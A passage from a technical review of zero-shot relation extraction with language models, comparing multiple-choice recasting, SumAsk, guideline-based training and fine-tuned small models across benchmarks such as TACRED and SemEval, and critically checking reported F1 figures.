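Here q and r are the percentages of question answering and relation extraction in the mixture. The constant b is the gain for a model trained on neither, e is the change in the gain for each percentage point of question answering, and f is the change for each point of relation extraction. Under the alignment hypothesis, b should be near zero, e positive and f negative. Under the easier-format view, b should be positive, and e and f should be near zero.

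Made-up values show why the mixtures have to vary. The first row of results is for b = 1, e = 0.2 and f = −0.5, and the second is for b = 7 with no effect of the mixture.

| Gain in F1 | No QA, no relation extraction | 30% QA, no relation extraction | 30% QA, 10% relation extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity matters | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| The format is easier | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The two views predict the same gain in the middle column, which resembles the mixtures used to train FLAN-T5. Zhang and colleagues' experiments all fall in or near that column, except the one with code-davinci-002. Both views may also be partly right, with b and e both positive, as the results for base models and for extra practice together suggest.

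Question answering teaches close reading as well as a format, so two further mixtures would help separate their effects. One would replace the multiple-choice questions with lettered arithmetic problems, which have the format but need little reading. The other would use reading comprehension questions that the model answers by copying from the passage. If the arithmetic mixture produces the larger gain from recasting, the format matters more than the reading practice, and a smaller gain would mean the reverse.

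The relation-extraction examples would need to use the plain prompt and relations that are not in the test. Otherwise a higher score could mean that the model had learned those relations rather than the format. The researchers should also use whole test sets, such as TACRED's, which has more than 15,000 sentences, because the samples of 1,000 are too small to detect a difference of a point or two.

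Testing this would take modest amounts of data and processor time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw large effects from about 100,000 training examples, and Zhang and colleagues needed only about two hours of processor time to test the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5.

A rougher test could use existing models, with no further training. Question answering makes up a much larger share of T0's datasets than of the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, the source of Tk-Instruct's training data. If familiarity with the format matters, recasting a rare task as multiple choice should help T0 more than Tk-Instruct. A difference between them would still be hard to interpret, because the two mixtures also differ in how their instructions are worded, and T0 performs poorly on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

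## Whether the gain holds for newer models and other rare tasks

The newest model in the 2023 comparison was the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Later models have had far more training of every kind, so recasting may no longer be worth the effort. In *Relation-Aware Prompting Makes Large Language Models Effective Zero-shot Relation Extractors*, Rahimi, Dumitru and Surdeanu (2025) tested the plain prompt and QA4RE on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using 1,000 random test sentences from each of the same four benchmarks.

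### The 2023 prompts on GPT-4.1

| Benchmark | Plain | Multiple choice (QA4RE) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 37.9 | 52.0 | +14.1 |
| TACREV | 55.0 | 53.4 | −1.6 |
| Re-TACRED | 70.5 | 76.3 | +5.8 |
| SemEval | 60.0 | 43.8 | −16.2 |
| Average | 55.9 | 56.4 | +0.5 |

The average gain has shrunk from 8.2 points for text-davinci-003 to half a point. The small loss on TACREV could be due to chance, but the loss on SemEval is much too large to be.

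Even the half-point gain depends on a figure that cannot be right. The paper reports an F1 of 37.9 for the plain prompt on TACRED, but its precision of 35.7 and recall of 51.6 give an F1 of 42.2 (2 × 35.7 × 51.6 / (35.7 + 51.6)). With 42.2, the plain prompt averages 56.9, half a point ahead of multiple choice. The ACL Anthology lists no correction for the paper by Rahimi and colleagues.

The plain prompt's recall on TACRED is doubtful too. TACRED and TACREV share their sentences and most of their labels, yet the plain prompt's recall differs by 26 points between the two datasets, compared with only 3 to 10 points for the other three prompts in the study. If its true recall on TACRED were 70, with the same precision, its F1 would be 47.3 and the gain from recasting there would be under five points.

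The plain prompt has caught up because newer models handle it better. Its average is about eight points higher with GPT-4.1 than with text-davinci-003, while the multiple-choice average rose only from 55.8 to 56.4. The contrast is clearest on SemEval, where the plain score rose from 36.0 to 60.0 and the multiple-choice score from 43.3 to 43.8.

This is compatible with the alignment hypothesis if OpenAI has since trained its models on more relation extraction, because the task would then no longer be rare. A more capable model may also cope better with awkward label names. Without OpenAI's training data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Neither explains why a very familiar format would lower the SemEval score by 16 points. The wording may be responsible, since Zhang and colleagues chose it using text-davinci-002 and examples from TACRED alone.

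GPT-4.1 is no better than its predecessors at answering none-of-the-above to a multiple-choice question. Its recall and precision imply that it named about 2.2 relations for every one present in TACRED and TACREV. The six 2023 models named at most 2.07 for every one present in TACRED.

### A different multiple-choice prompt

Rahimi and colleagues also developed their own method, relation-aware prompting, which keeps the multiple-choice question but gives the model much more to work with:

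1. The model summarises how the two named things are related and ignores the rest of the sentence.
2. The types of the two things rule out impossible relations. SemEval has no types, so the model reads the relation definitions and picks three candidates, to which the researchers add none-of-the-above.
3. The model invents example sentences for the relations, each built around a subject, a verb and an object.
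4. A final multiple-choice question combines all this with the definitions and parts of the instructions written for the datasets' human annotators. The options are readable labels, such as "founded by" for "org:founded_by".

On SemEval, where the sentences are short, they skip the summary and ask a separate question about direction, such as whether the first thing is the instrument of the second or the reverse.

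With GPT-4.1, this method averaged 72.9, 16.5 points above QA4RE. Its lead ranged from 1.3 points on Re-TACRED to 38.3 on SemEval. On TACRED, precision rose from 38.0 to 56.0 while recall fell from 82.1 to 72.5, so the extra material mainly reduced how often the model named relations that weren't there.

The options are also plainer than QA4RE's. Text-davinci-003 gained much from multiple choice only when the options were full statements, but GPT-4.1 did better with short labels, at least when the prompt explained them.

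The researchers removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. They used two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, and separate samples of 1,000 sentences. The table shows the change in F1.

| Part removed | TACRED, GPT-4o mini | TACRED, Gemma 3 | SemEval, GPT-4o mini | SemEval, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and guidelines | −1.0 | −2.9 | −6.2 | −7.2 |
| Summary | −4.7 | −7.4 | Not used | Not used |
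| Shortlist of relations | −16.8 | −19.0 | −4.1 | −3.0 |

The shortlist matters most on TACRED, but it can't explain the lead over QA4RE there, because QA4RE's prompts also leave out relations that do not fit the types. The summary is the most likely source of that lead. On SemEval, the definitions and the shortlist each add three to seven points, which leaves most of the 38-point lead unexplained. The separate question about direction may account for much of the rest, since QA4RE makes the model choose the relation and its direction together from 19 options, but the ablation does not cover that question.

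It also doesn't cover the multiple-choice format, which every version kept. The same summary, definitions and shortlist might work just as well with a plain request for a label. The comparison with QA4RE is somewhat uneven because Rahimi and colleagues used a small labelled sample, with a few examples of each relation, to choose the parts of their prompt, while QA4RE kept its 2023 wording.

### Old scores in newer comparisons

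Several later papers include QA4RE as a baseline, but a recent table does not always contain recent results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in Zero-shot Relation Extraction*, report these F1 scores for ChatGPT:

| Method | TACRED | SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.9 | 19.4 |
| QA4RE | 44.2 | 32.3 |
| Self-prompting | 57.1 | 52.7 |

The first two rows are copied from the 2023 results, so they add no evidence about QA4RE. Only the last row is new, and it comes from the same March 2023 version of ChatGPT. In self-prompting, the model generates sentences that express each relation and is then given the ones most similar to the test sentence as solved examples.

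The quality of those examples matters. Liu and colleagues tested self-prompting on two other relation datasets, with ten relations to choose from. Compared with the plain prompt, examples that the model simply made up lowered F1 from 71.2 to 66.8 on Wiki-ZSL and left it at about 80 on FewRel. When the researchers also varied the wording and limited repeated names, F1 reached 80.0 on Wiki-ZSL and 84.3 on FewRel. Good examples can bring a sizeable gain without turning the task into a different one.

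In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) cut each sentence down to the words that connect the two named things, and also train the model. Their baselines include QA4RE with text-davinci-003 on eight datasets. They took its scores on the four usual benchmarks from earlier work and ran it themselves on the other four. Two of the copied scores, 67.3 on Re-TACRED and 44.1 on SemEval, are the 2023 results for FLAN-T5 XXL. Text-davinci-003 had scored 61.2 and 43.3.

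The four new runs apply QA4RE to other kinds of text, but the only plain-prompt scores reported alongside them come from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Plain prompt, Qwen2.5 14B | QA4RE, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| NYT11 (news) | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| SciERC (scientific papers) | 17.3 | 51.7 |
| FOBIE (scientific papers) | 16.5 | 58.5 |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 20.1 | 52.6 |

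The large differences in the last three rows could come from the model, the prompt or the scoring. On SciERC, the published counts show that Qwen was right in 422 of 2,455 cases. That is 17.2 per cent, almost exactly its published F1, so Yang and colleagues seem to have counted none-of-the-above as an ordinary label. Their hallucination rates for QA4RE (the share of none-of-the-above cases in which a model names a relation) are also hard to trust. For five of the eight datasets, QA4RE's hallucination rate and F1 add up to exactly 100, although nothing in the definitions of the two measures links them.

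The Qwen results are more informative on their own. With the plain prompt, the model named a relation for 1,430 of the 1,475 SciERC pairs that had none, or 97 per cent. The 72-billion-parameter version still did so for 87 per cent, so greater size did little to reduce this error.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) reports plain-prompt scores for 2026 models, but none for a recast version of the task. On seven general datasets, including TACRED and SemEval, GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 66. These averages are not comparable with GPT-4.1's 55.9 because five of the datasets are different and the TACRED prompts left out the entity types.

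Even strong models can still have trouble with the plain format. Christou and Tsoumakas excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro from their main comparison because its answers did not match the permitted labels. GPT-5.4 scored 83 on their biographical dataset, but its average of 57.8 over their two literary datasets implies a score of only about 33 on the other, which is fiction. The fiction dataset has 137 relations, and its reference labels came from GPT-4o, so some of the errors may be disagreements with that model. Multiple choice would not be an easy alternative for this dataset, since each question would have 138 options.

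### Summarise-and-ask prompting

Relation extraction can also be turned into question answering without multiple choice. Li, Wang and Ke (2023), in *Revisiting Large Language Models as Zero-shot Relation Extractors*, think the plain prompt fails because the model must work out how two entities are related, understand each label, and match the relation to a label all at once. Their method, SumAsk, separates these steps.

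In one of their examples, a sentence mentions Gaetano Savi, a professor of botany at Pisa, and the task is to identify the relation between Savi and botany. The model first summarises how the two are connected. For each possible relation, it then writes a yes/no question, such as whether botany was Savi's field of work, and answers it from the summary. If every answer is no, the result is none-of-the-above.

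Several relations may get a yes, so SumAsk needs a way to choose between them. It runs each step k times, turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how widely the outputs are scattered:

u = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ d(zᵢ, z̄)

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers for output i, z̄ is the average of all k lists, and d is the distance between the two. A small u means the model produced much the same output every time. SumAsk multiplies the values of u for the summary, the question and the answer, then picks the relation with the smallest product. With made-up values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for "field of work", the product is 0.006. If "employer" had 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, its product would be 0.018, so SumAsk would pick "field of work".

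Li and colleagues report that SumAsk improved on the plain prompt in every setting, by 5.2 to 48.3 per cent. They also say that ChatGPT with SumAsk beat the best fully trained system on TACRED by 2.8 points. Rahimi and colleagues obtained the original code, ran SumAsk on GPT-4.1 and got much weaker results.

| Benchmark | Plain | SumAsk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 37.9 (42.2 if recalculated) | 54.7 | +16.8 (+12.5) |
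| TACREV | 55.0 | 56.8 | +1.8 |
| Re-TACRED | 70.5 | 67.5 | −3.0 |
| SemEval | 60.0 | 15.8 | −44.2 |

On SemEval, SumAsk's precision and recall were nearly equal, so it predicted about the right number of relations, but only about one in six was correct. It could detect that a relation was present but usually chose the wrong one. Like the entailment version that had failed with text-davinci-003, SumAsk evaluates each relation separately instead of comparing the candidates.

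SumAsk also seems to get worse as the list of relations grows. Liu and colleagues set its published scores for ChatGPT beside scores for their own plain prompt:

| Relations to choose from | Wiki-ZSL, plain | Wiki-ZSL, SumAsk | FewRel, plain | FewRel, SumAsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 75.3 |
| 10 | 59.4 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 62.8 |
| 15 | 59.0 | 41.9 | 65.5 | 42.9 |

SumAsk leads in only two of the six comparisons and trails by 17 to 23 points with 15 relations. However, the plain scores are not very stable. For ten relations on Wiki-ZSL, Liu and colleagues report a plain score of 59.4 in this comparison and 71.2 in their test of self-prompting. With the higher figure, SumAsk would lead in only one comparison.

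Published SumAsk scores on TACRED vary just as much. Yang and colleagues list 79.6, Liu and colleagues list 57.7, and the GPT-4.1 rerun produced 54.7. The differences probably reflect different ways of scoring none-of-the-above, which makes the claim about beating fully trained systems unreliable.

### Finding the names as well as the relation

QA4RE can build its answer options because the dataset already marks the two entities. In entity recognition or full extraction from a document, the model has to find the entities itself, so there is no ready-made list to choose from. ChatIE, an earlier system described by Li and colleagues, works around this by turning extraction into a conversation with two stages of questions. They say it beat some fully trained models on several datasets, but note that it was tested on few benchmarks.

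A narrower change of format made almost no difference in biomedical extraction. *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo on extracting relations from seven datasets. The average F1 was 41.6 when the researchers formally defined the structure of the output and 41.9 when the software inferred it from the prompt. This comparison tests only how the model writes its answer, because neither version turned the task into question answering.

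Their error analysis suggests that multiple choice would have fixed few of the mistakes. GPT-4-turbo nearly always used the permitted relation types, and it rarely chose the wrong one when it had found the right names. More often it got the boundaries of a name slightly wrong, such as extracting "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" where the reference answer was "psychosis". It also missed many relations in texts that contained more than a few.

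Changing the model helped more than changing the output format, though not on every dataset. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, averaged 44.9. It raised the score from 9.1 to 23.2 on BioRED, which has eight relation types, but lowered it from 53.3 to 47.3 on GDA, which has one.

### Recasting the training tasks

Wang, Yang and Wang (2023), in *FinGPT*, recast entity recognition and relation extraction in the training data instead of the test prompt. They wanted models to judge whether financial text was positive or negative without training on that task. When they first trained models on the two extraction tasks in their usual form, the models made up answers and responded inconsistently to the listed options. The researchers attribute this to too little variety in the instructions.

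They therefore turned both tasks into classification, giving the model the entity or the pair of names and having it choose the type or relation from a list. The researchers consider this an improvement, but they give no scores for the first attempt, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

The results after recasting were mixed. The six models' F1 ranged from 0.576 to 0.803 on one sentiment dataset and from 0.517 to 0.631 on the other. BLOOM and Qwen tied for the lowest score on both and often just answered "positive". The test conditions were also fairly favorable to the models, since the researchers removed all neutral examples and chose which version of each model to keep by its error on sentiment analysis.

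In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on the original and recast versions together, along with sentiment analysis and headline classification, and compared them with models trained on a single task. Relation extraction improved for all six models, by 15 to 36 points of F1. Entity recognition got slightly worse for four and better for two. One of those two, Llama 2, gained either 4.1 points or 0.5, because the paper gives its starting score as 0.637 in one place and 0.673 in another. The researchers suspect that the models trained on relation extraction alone had not trained enough. The combined run also added other tasks, so the large gain in relation extraction is weak evidence for recasting.

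El Khettari, Quiniou and Chaffron (2025) also combined training with recasting in their work on gut microbes. In *Summarization for Generative Relation Extraction in the Microbiome Domain*, they compared a direct prompt with a method that summarises the relevant passage and then trains a model on the summaries.

| Model | Direct prompt | Summaries plus training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.8 | 59.7 |
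| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3 | 24.5 |

These scores are F1 averaged over 23 labels, including none-of-the-above, with common labels counting for more. The experiment has no version trained on the original passages and none that uses summaries without training, so how much the summaries contributed is unknown.

A lettered answer might prevent some of the direct prompt's errors. Llama 2 wrote "Reduce" when the permitted label was "Decrease", and even after training, Mistral produced "experience", "experiences" and "experiencer" as if they were separate relations. El Khettari and colleagues did not try multiple choice, which would have removed such variants. It could not have stopped a model from favouring a few labels, as BioMistral did with the direct prompt when it used only six of the 23.

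## Whether training on the rare task works better than recasting it

Language models score much higher on relation extraction when researchers add it to the models' training. We would expect this if the models were weak at the task because it was rare in their training, but it is only weak evidence for that explanation, because extra training raises scores on common tasks too. A model trained on a benchmark also learns the annotators' particular decisions about what counts as an instance of each relation, which no prompt format supplies.

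### What a model learns from a benchmark

Some labeling conventions are hard to guess. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) describes a TACREV sentence about a man sent to Cuba as a spy, where the correct label is that he lived there. The labels in another dataset, NYT, came from matching database facts to newspaper sentences. One NYT sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw, and its label is place of birth. A careful reader could not infer that label from the sentence, but a model trained on thousands of similar sentences can learn to expect it.

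Arzt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset and tested it on another with the same relations to see how much of the benefit of training carries over. The scores are macro-F1.

| Trained on | Tested on | No training | After this training | Trained on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACREV | Biographical (Wikipedia) | 24 | 69 | 79 |
| TACREV | NYT | 31 | 62 | 87 |
| NYT | Biographical (Wikipedia) | 24 | 30 | 79 |
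| NYT | TACREV | 58 | 45 | 82 |

Training on TACREV carried over well to the Wikipedia dataset, where it raised the score by 45 points. Training on the Wikipedia dataset itself would have raised it by 55. The other ten points depend on something specific to that dataset, which could be its style of text as well as its conventions.

Training on NYT gave the model a score of 87 on NYT's own test but left it 13 points worse on TACREV than with no training. A model can therefore score high on one benchmark while losing ability elsewhere. Arzt and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once. The relations were the same throughout, so the experiment tests transfer to new data, not to new relations.

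### Instruction tuning on extraction tasks

In *Do Instruction-tuned Large Language Models Help with Relation Extraction?*, Li, Polat and Groth followed up Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models had seen too little relation extraction. They trained Dolly-v2-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 102,400 examples from REBEL, a Wikipedia dataset with 1,079 relations. The model had to find the names as well as the relation. It reached an F1 of 28.5, compared with 68.9 for GenIE, a specialised system trained on about thirty times as many examples.

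Two people then checked its answers for 100 texts. They judged 66.5 per cent of the extracted relations correct, although precision against REBEL's labels was only 36.6 per cent. Of the 274 relations that both accepted, 184 were missing from the labels. Some of GenIE's lead may come from learning which true relations REBEL leaves out. Li and colleagues give no score for Dolly before the training, so we can't tell how much the training reduced its original weakness.

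Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *InstructUIE*, trained the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, the size that gained 8.6 points from recasting, on a much wider range of extraction tasks. They used up to 10,000 examples from each of 32 datasets covering names, relations and events. Every prompt listed the permitted labels. They also rewrote awkward labels in plain English, changing "people person place_of_birth" to "place of birth", so the training included some of the readable wording that recasting provides.

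InstructUIE averaged an F1 of 68.0 on eight relation datasets that were in its training. To test generalisation, the researchers trained a version without FewRel and Wiki-ZSL, then tested it on five unseen relations at a time. It scored 39.6 on FewRel and 35.2 on Wiki-ZSL. The datasets differ, so the drop of about 30 points does not show exactly how much new relations lower the score, but the lower figures are the relevant ones for a user with a new list of relations. InstructUIE's best score on a familiar dataset was 90.5 on NYT, whose labels had carried over badly in the experiments with Llama.

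Even the lower scores beat ChatGPT's 10.0 and 13.1 on the same two tests. But most of ChatGPT's trouble in the InstructUIE test was probably in finding both names and getting their boundaries exactly right, which the test required. When Liu and colleagues marked the two names for ChatGPT and offered five FewRel relations, it scored 90.3 with a plain prompt. How much of a phrase counts as the name also depends on the labelling convention. ChatGPT's low scores are therefore weaker support for the rarity explanation than they first appear, even though training on some relations seemed to help with others.

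### Putting the conventions in the prompt

Annotators learn a dataset's conventions from written guidelines, which can also be included in a model's prompt. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) trained Code-LLaMA 7B, a model specialised in programming, on prompts that present each label as Python code, with its definition and a few examples as comments. To make the model use the definitions instead of relying on familiar label names, they sometimes replaced the names with placeholders such as LABEL_1, and they deleted some labels at random. Their baseline was trained on the same data without the guidelines.

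| Test | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets seen in training, average F1 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| ACE05 relations, seen in training | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| Unseen datasets, average F1 | 42.3 | 55.3 |

Guidelines made no difference on familiar datasets, presumably because the model had already learned the conventions from thousands of labelled examples. They added 13 points on unfamiliar datasets, which is the clearest measurement of how much a model misses when it gets only label names. The score fell to 49.9 when the examples were removed from the guidelines, so the examples mattered as well as the definitions. However, the unfamiliar datasets covered names and events but not relations, so the size of the benefit for relation extraction is unknown.

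Written guidelines did not always override earlier training. The news datasets in GoLLIE's training label political parties as organisations, and the model often kept doing so when a new dataset had a separate label for parties. In another dataset, the guidelines counted years as times, but the annotators had not marked them. GoLLIE followed the guidelines and so scored 3.5 on the time label. Sainz and colleagues expect the method to work best where labels have clear boundaries, and a none-of-the-above label rarely does.

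*R1-RE* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested guidelines on relation classification itself, using SemEval and MDKG, a private dataset about mental illness with a different set of relations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on one dataset and tested it on both, always with the relevant guidelines in the prompt. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model to produce the correct label, with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward of 3 for a correct label, −0.5 for a wrong one and −3 for an answer in the wrong form. The table shows accuracy.

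| Model | SemEval | MDKG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on SemEval | 92.4 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on SemEval | 91.8 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuned on MDKG | 51.3 | 90.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on MDKG | 66.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no further training | 81.0 | 70.2 |

Fine-tuning on SemEval added 54 points on SemEval and 15 on MDKG, so only about a quarter of the gain carried over to a new label set. With reinforcement learning, more than half of the gain carried over. The trained model's answers grew from about 200 tokens to 500 or more, and Dai and colleagues found that the model compared the sentence with one definition after another, as a human annotator would. Adding a third relation dataset to the training raised the MDKG score to 69.7, almost as high as GPT-4.1 mini's.

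These results are the best support in this literature for the idea that training on relation extraction improves the skill itself, because MDKG shares neither labels nor subject matter with SemEval. They also suggest that a score on a model's own training benchmark overstates that improvement several times over. They do not show whether the training had to be on relation extraction, since a model trained in the same way to apply written definitions in some other task might have improved as much.

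### Small fine-tuned models and GPT-5.4

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) pooled the training data of seven general relation datasets and used it to fine-tune models small enough for a home computer. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged an F1 of 82.8 on the seven test sets, more than 13 points ahead of GPT-5.4. The table includes three of the seven datasets, among them GIDS, which has only four relations.

| Model | Solved examples in prompt | TACRED | SemEval | GIDS | Average of seven |
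|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 2 | 64.7 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 0 | 49.6 | 64.6 | 50.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0 | 63.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 53.1 | 71.0 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 44.5 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 66.2 |

The half-billion-parameter model needed two solved examples in its prompt to reach 82.8. A version trained and tested without them led GPT-5.4 by only two points, but scored lower on all three datasets shown. The 3-billion-parameter Llama did not need the examples, so its lead comes from the training.

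This is a fair comparison of two ways to label these datasets, but it does not test the models' abilities under equal conditions. The small models had trained on up to 200,000 sentences labelled under the same conventions as the test data. The large models received only a list of label names, without definitions, guidelines or examples, and their answers were limited to 64 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. RoBERTa-base, an older classifier with 125 million parameters, averaged 82.6 after training on each dataset, so the advantage comes from task-specific training in general.

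Two of the datasets show how much conventions can matter. In CoNLL04, the types of the two entities completely determine the relation, so a lookup table scores 100 without using the sentence. GPT-5.4 received the same types in its prompt but scored 92.6, because its prompt did not include the table. In the fiction dataset, 90 of the 137 labels fall outside the annotation scheme and account for only 2.3 per cent of the relations. The list of labels given to GPT-5.4 included all 90 and did not indicate that they were rare. When Christou and Tsoumakas treated these labels as none-of-the-above, GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 32.4 to 44.0, while that of a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model rose only from 74.9 to 75.7.

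Their protocol did not include QA4RE, so it does not directly compare training with recasting. On TACRED, the small model leads GPT-5.4 by 12 points, about as much as multiple choice added for text-davinci-003. But results with GPT-4.1 were mixed, so GPT-5.4 might not gain as much.

Listing the allowed labels in the prompt lowered the fine-tuned models' F1 by 3.2 points on average, and lowered it on eight of the nine datasets. The drop was 4.7 points for models under a billion parameters and 2.1 for the 3-billion-parameter models. Christou and Tsoumakas infer that the models had already learned the labels in training.

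The trained models must also have learned to recognise the datasets. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, and different datasets name the same relation differently. One model, for example, answered "inception", a Wikidata label, where TACRED has "org:founded". Since the prompt without a list of labels never names the dataset, a model can choose the right label only by inferring from the text which dataset the sentence belongs to. This helps on a benchmark but not on other documents. The finding doesn't apply to GPT-5.4 or Claude, which always had the list and would have had to guess the labels without it.

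### Generating training data from unlabelled text

Users who have plenty of documents but no labels could let a model write the training examples. Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, built a model called Bonito to do this. They trained it on 38 datasets from P3, the prompt collection behind T0, with the inputs and outputs rearranged. Bonito receives a passage and the name of a task type, such as yes/no question answering, and writes a question about the passage together with its answer. The user then trains another model on these examples.

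The researchers tested Bonito on seven datasets from fields such as medicine and contract law. For three models that were already instruction-tuned, training on Bonito's examples raised the average F1 by 22.1 points. Continuing to train them to predict the text of the same documents lowered it by 0.8 points, so the benefit came from the tasks and not from exposure to the subject. The examples were far from perfect. When GPT-4o was given the generated tasks, its answers matched Bonito's on 71 to 77 per cent of them.

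Bonito doesn't use the target dataset's labels, so it is unlikely to teach a model that dataset's conventions. A gain from this method is therefore better evidence of improved skill than a gain from fine-tuning on a benchmark. But five of the seven datasets were question answering, which is common in the public mixtures, and two of the three models had already been trained on T0's data. If models could still gain 22 points on tasks like these, a similar gain on relation extraction would not show that rarity had been the problem.

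Nayak and colleagues did not test relation extraction. A generator trained on a public mixture has probably been trained on few relation examples, so the same shortage could limit the generator. *M-BRe*, a 2025 method, instead uses large language models to find training examples for relation extraction in unlabelled text. Another option is to have Bonito write entailment tasks from the user's documents, train a model on them, and then recast the relations as entailment. This would combine training with recasting and still need no labelled relations.

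### Labels, cost and changes to the list of relations

| Option | Labelled data for the new relations | Training | When the list of relations changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasting as multiple choice | None, but a template for each relation | None | Write templates for the new relations |
| Fine-tuning on the target dataset | Usually thousands of sentences | About 16 hours on one consumer graphics card for Qwen2.5-0.5B | Label more sentences and retrain |
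| Training on other extraction datasets, with guidelines | None | Once, for all later label sets | Write new definitions and examples |
| Generating examples with Bonito | None, but thousands of unlabelled passages | Once for each new field or task type | Untested for relation extraction |

Writing templates takes much less labour than labelling sentences. The TACRED templates for the 2021 entailment system took about ten and a half hours to write. Labelling the roughly 6,800 sentences that an ordinary classifier needed to match it would take 38 hours, assuming 20 seconds a sentence. Fine-tuning becomes the better choice when the list of relations is stable and there are many documents to process, because a small model is fast to run. Christou and Tsoumakas estimate about 22 milliseconds a sentence for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

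When a user adds a relation to the list, a recast prompt needs only one more option, but a fine-tuned model needs new labels and corrections to old ones. Suppose the new relation is rivalry. Every old training sentence about two rival candidates is labeled none-of-the-above, which is now wrong, so someone has to recheck the negative examples, which make up four-fifths of the data in TACRED.
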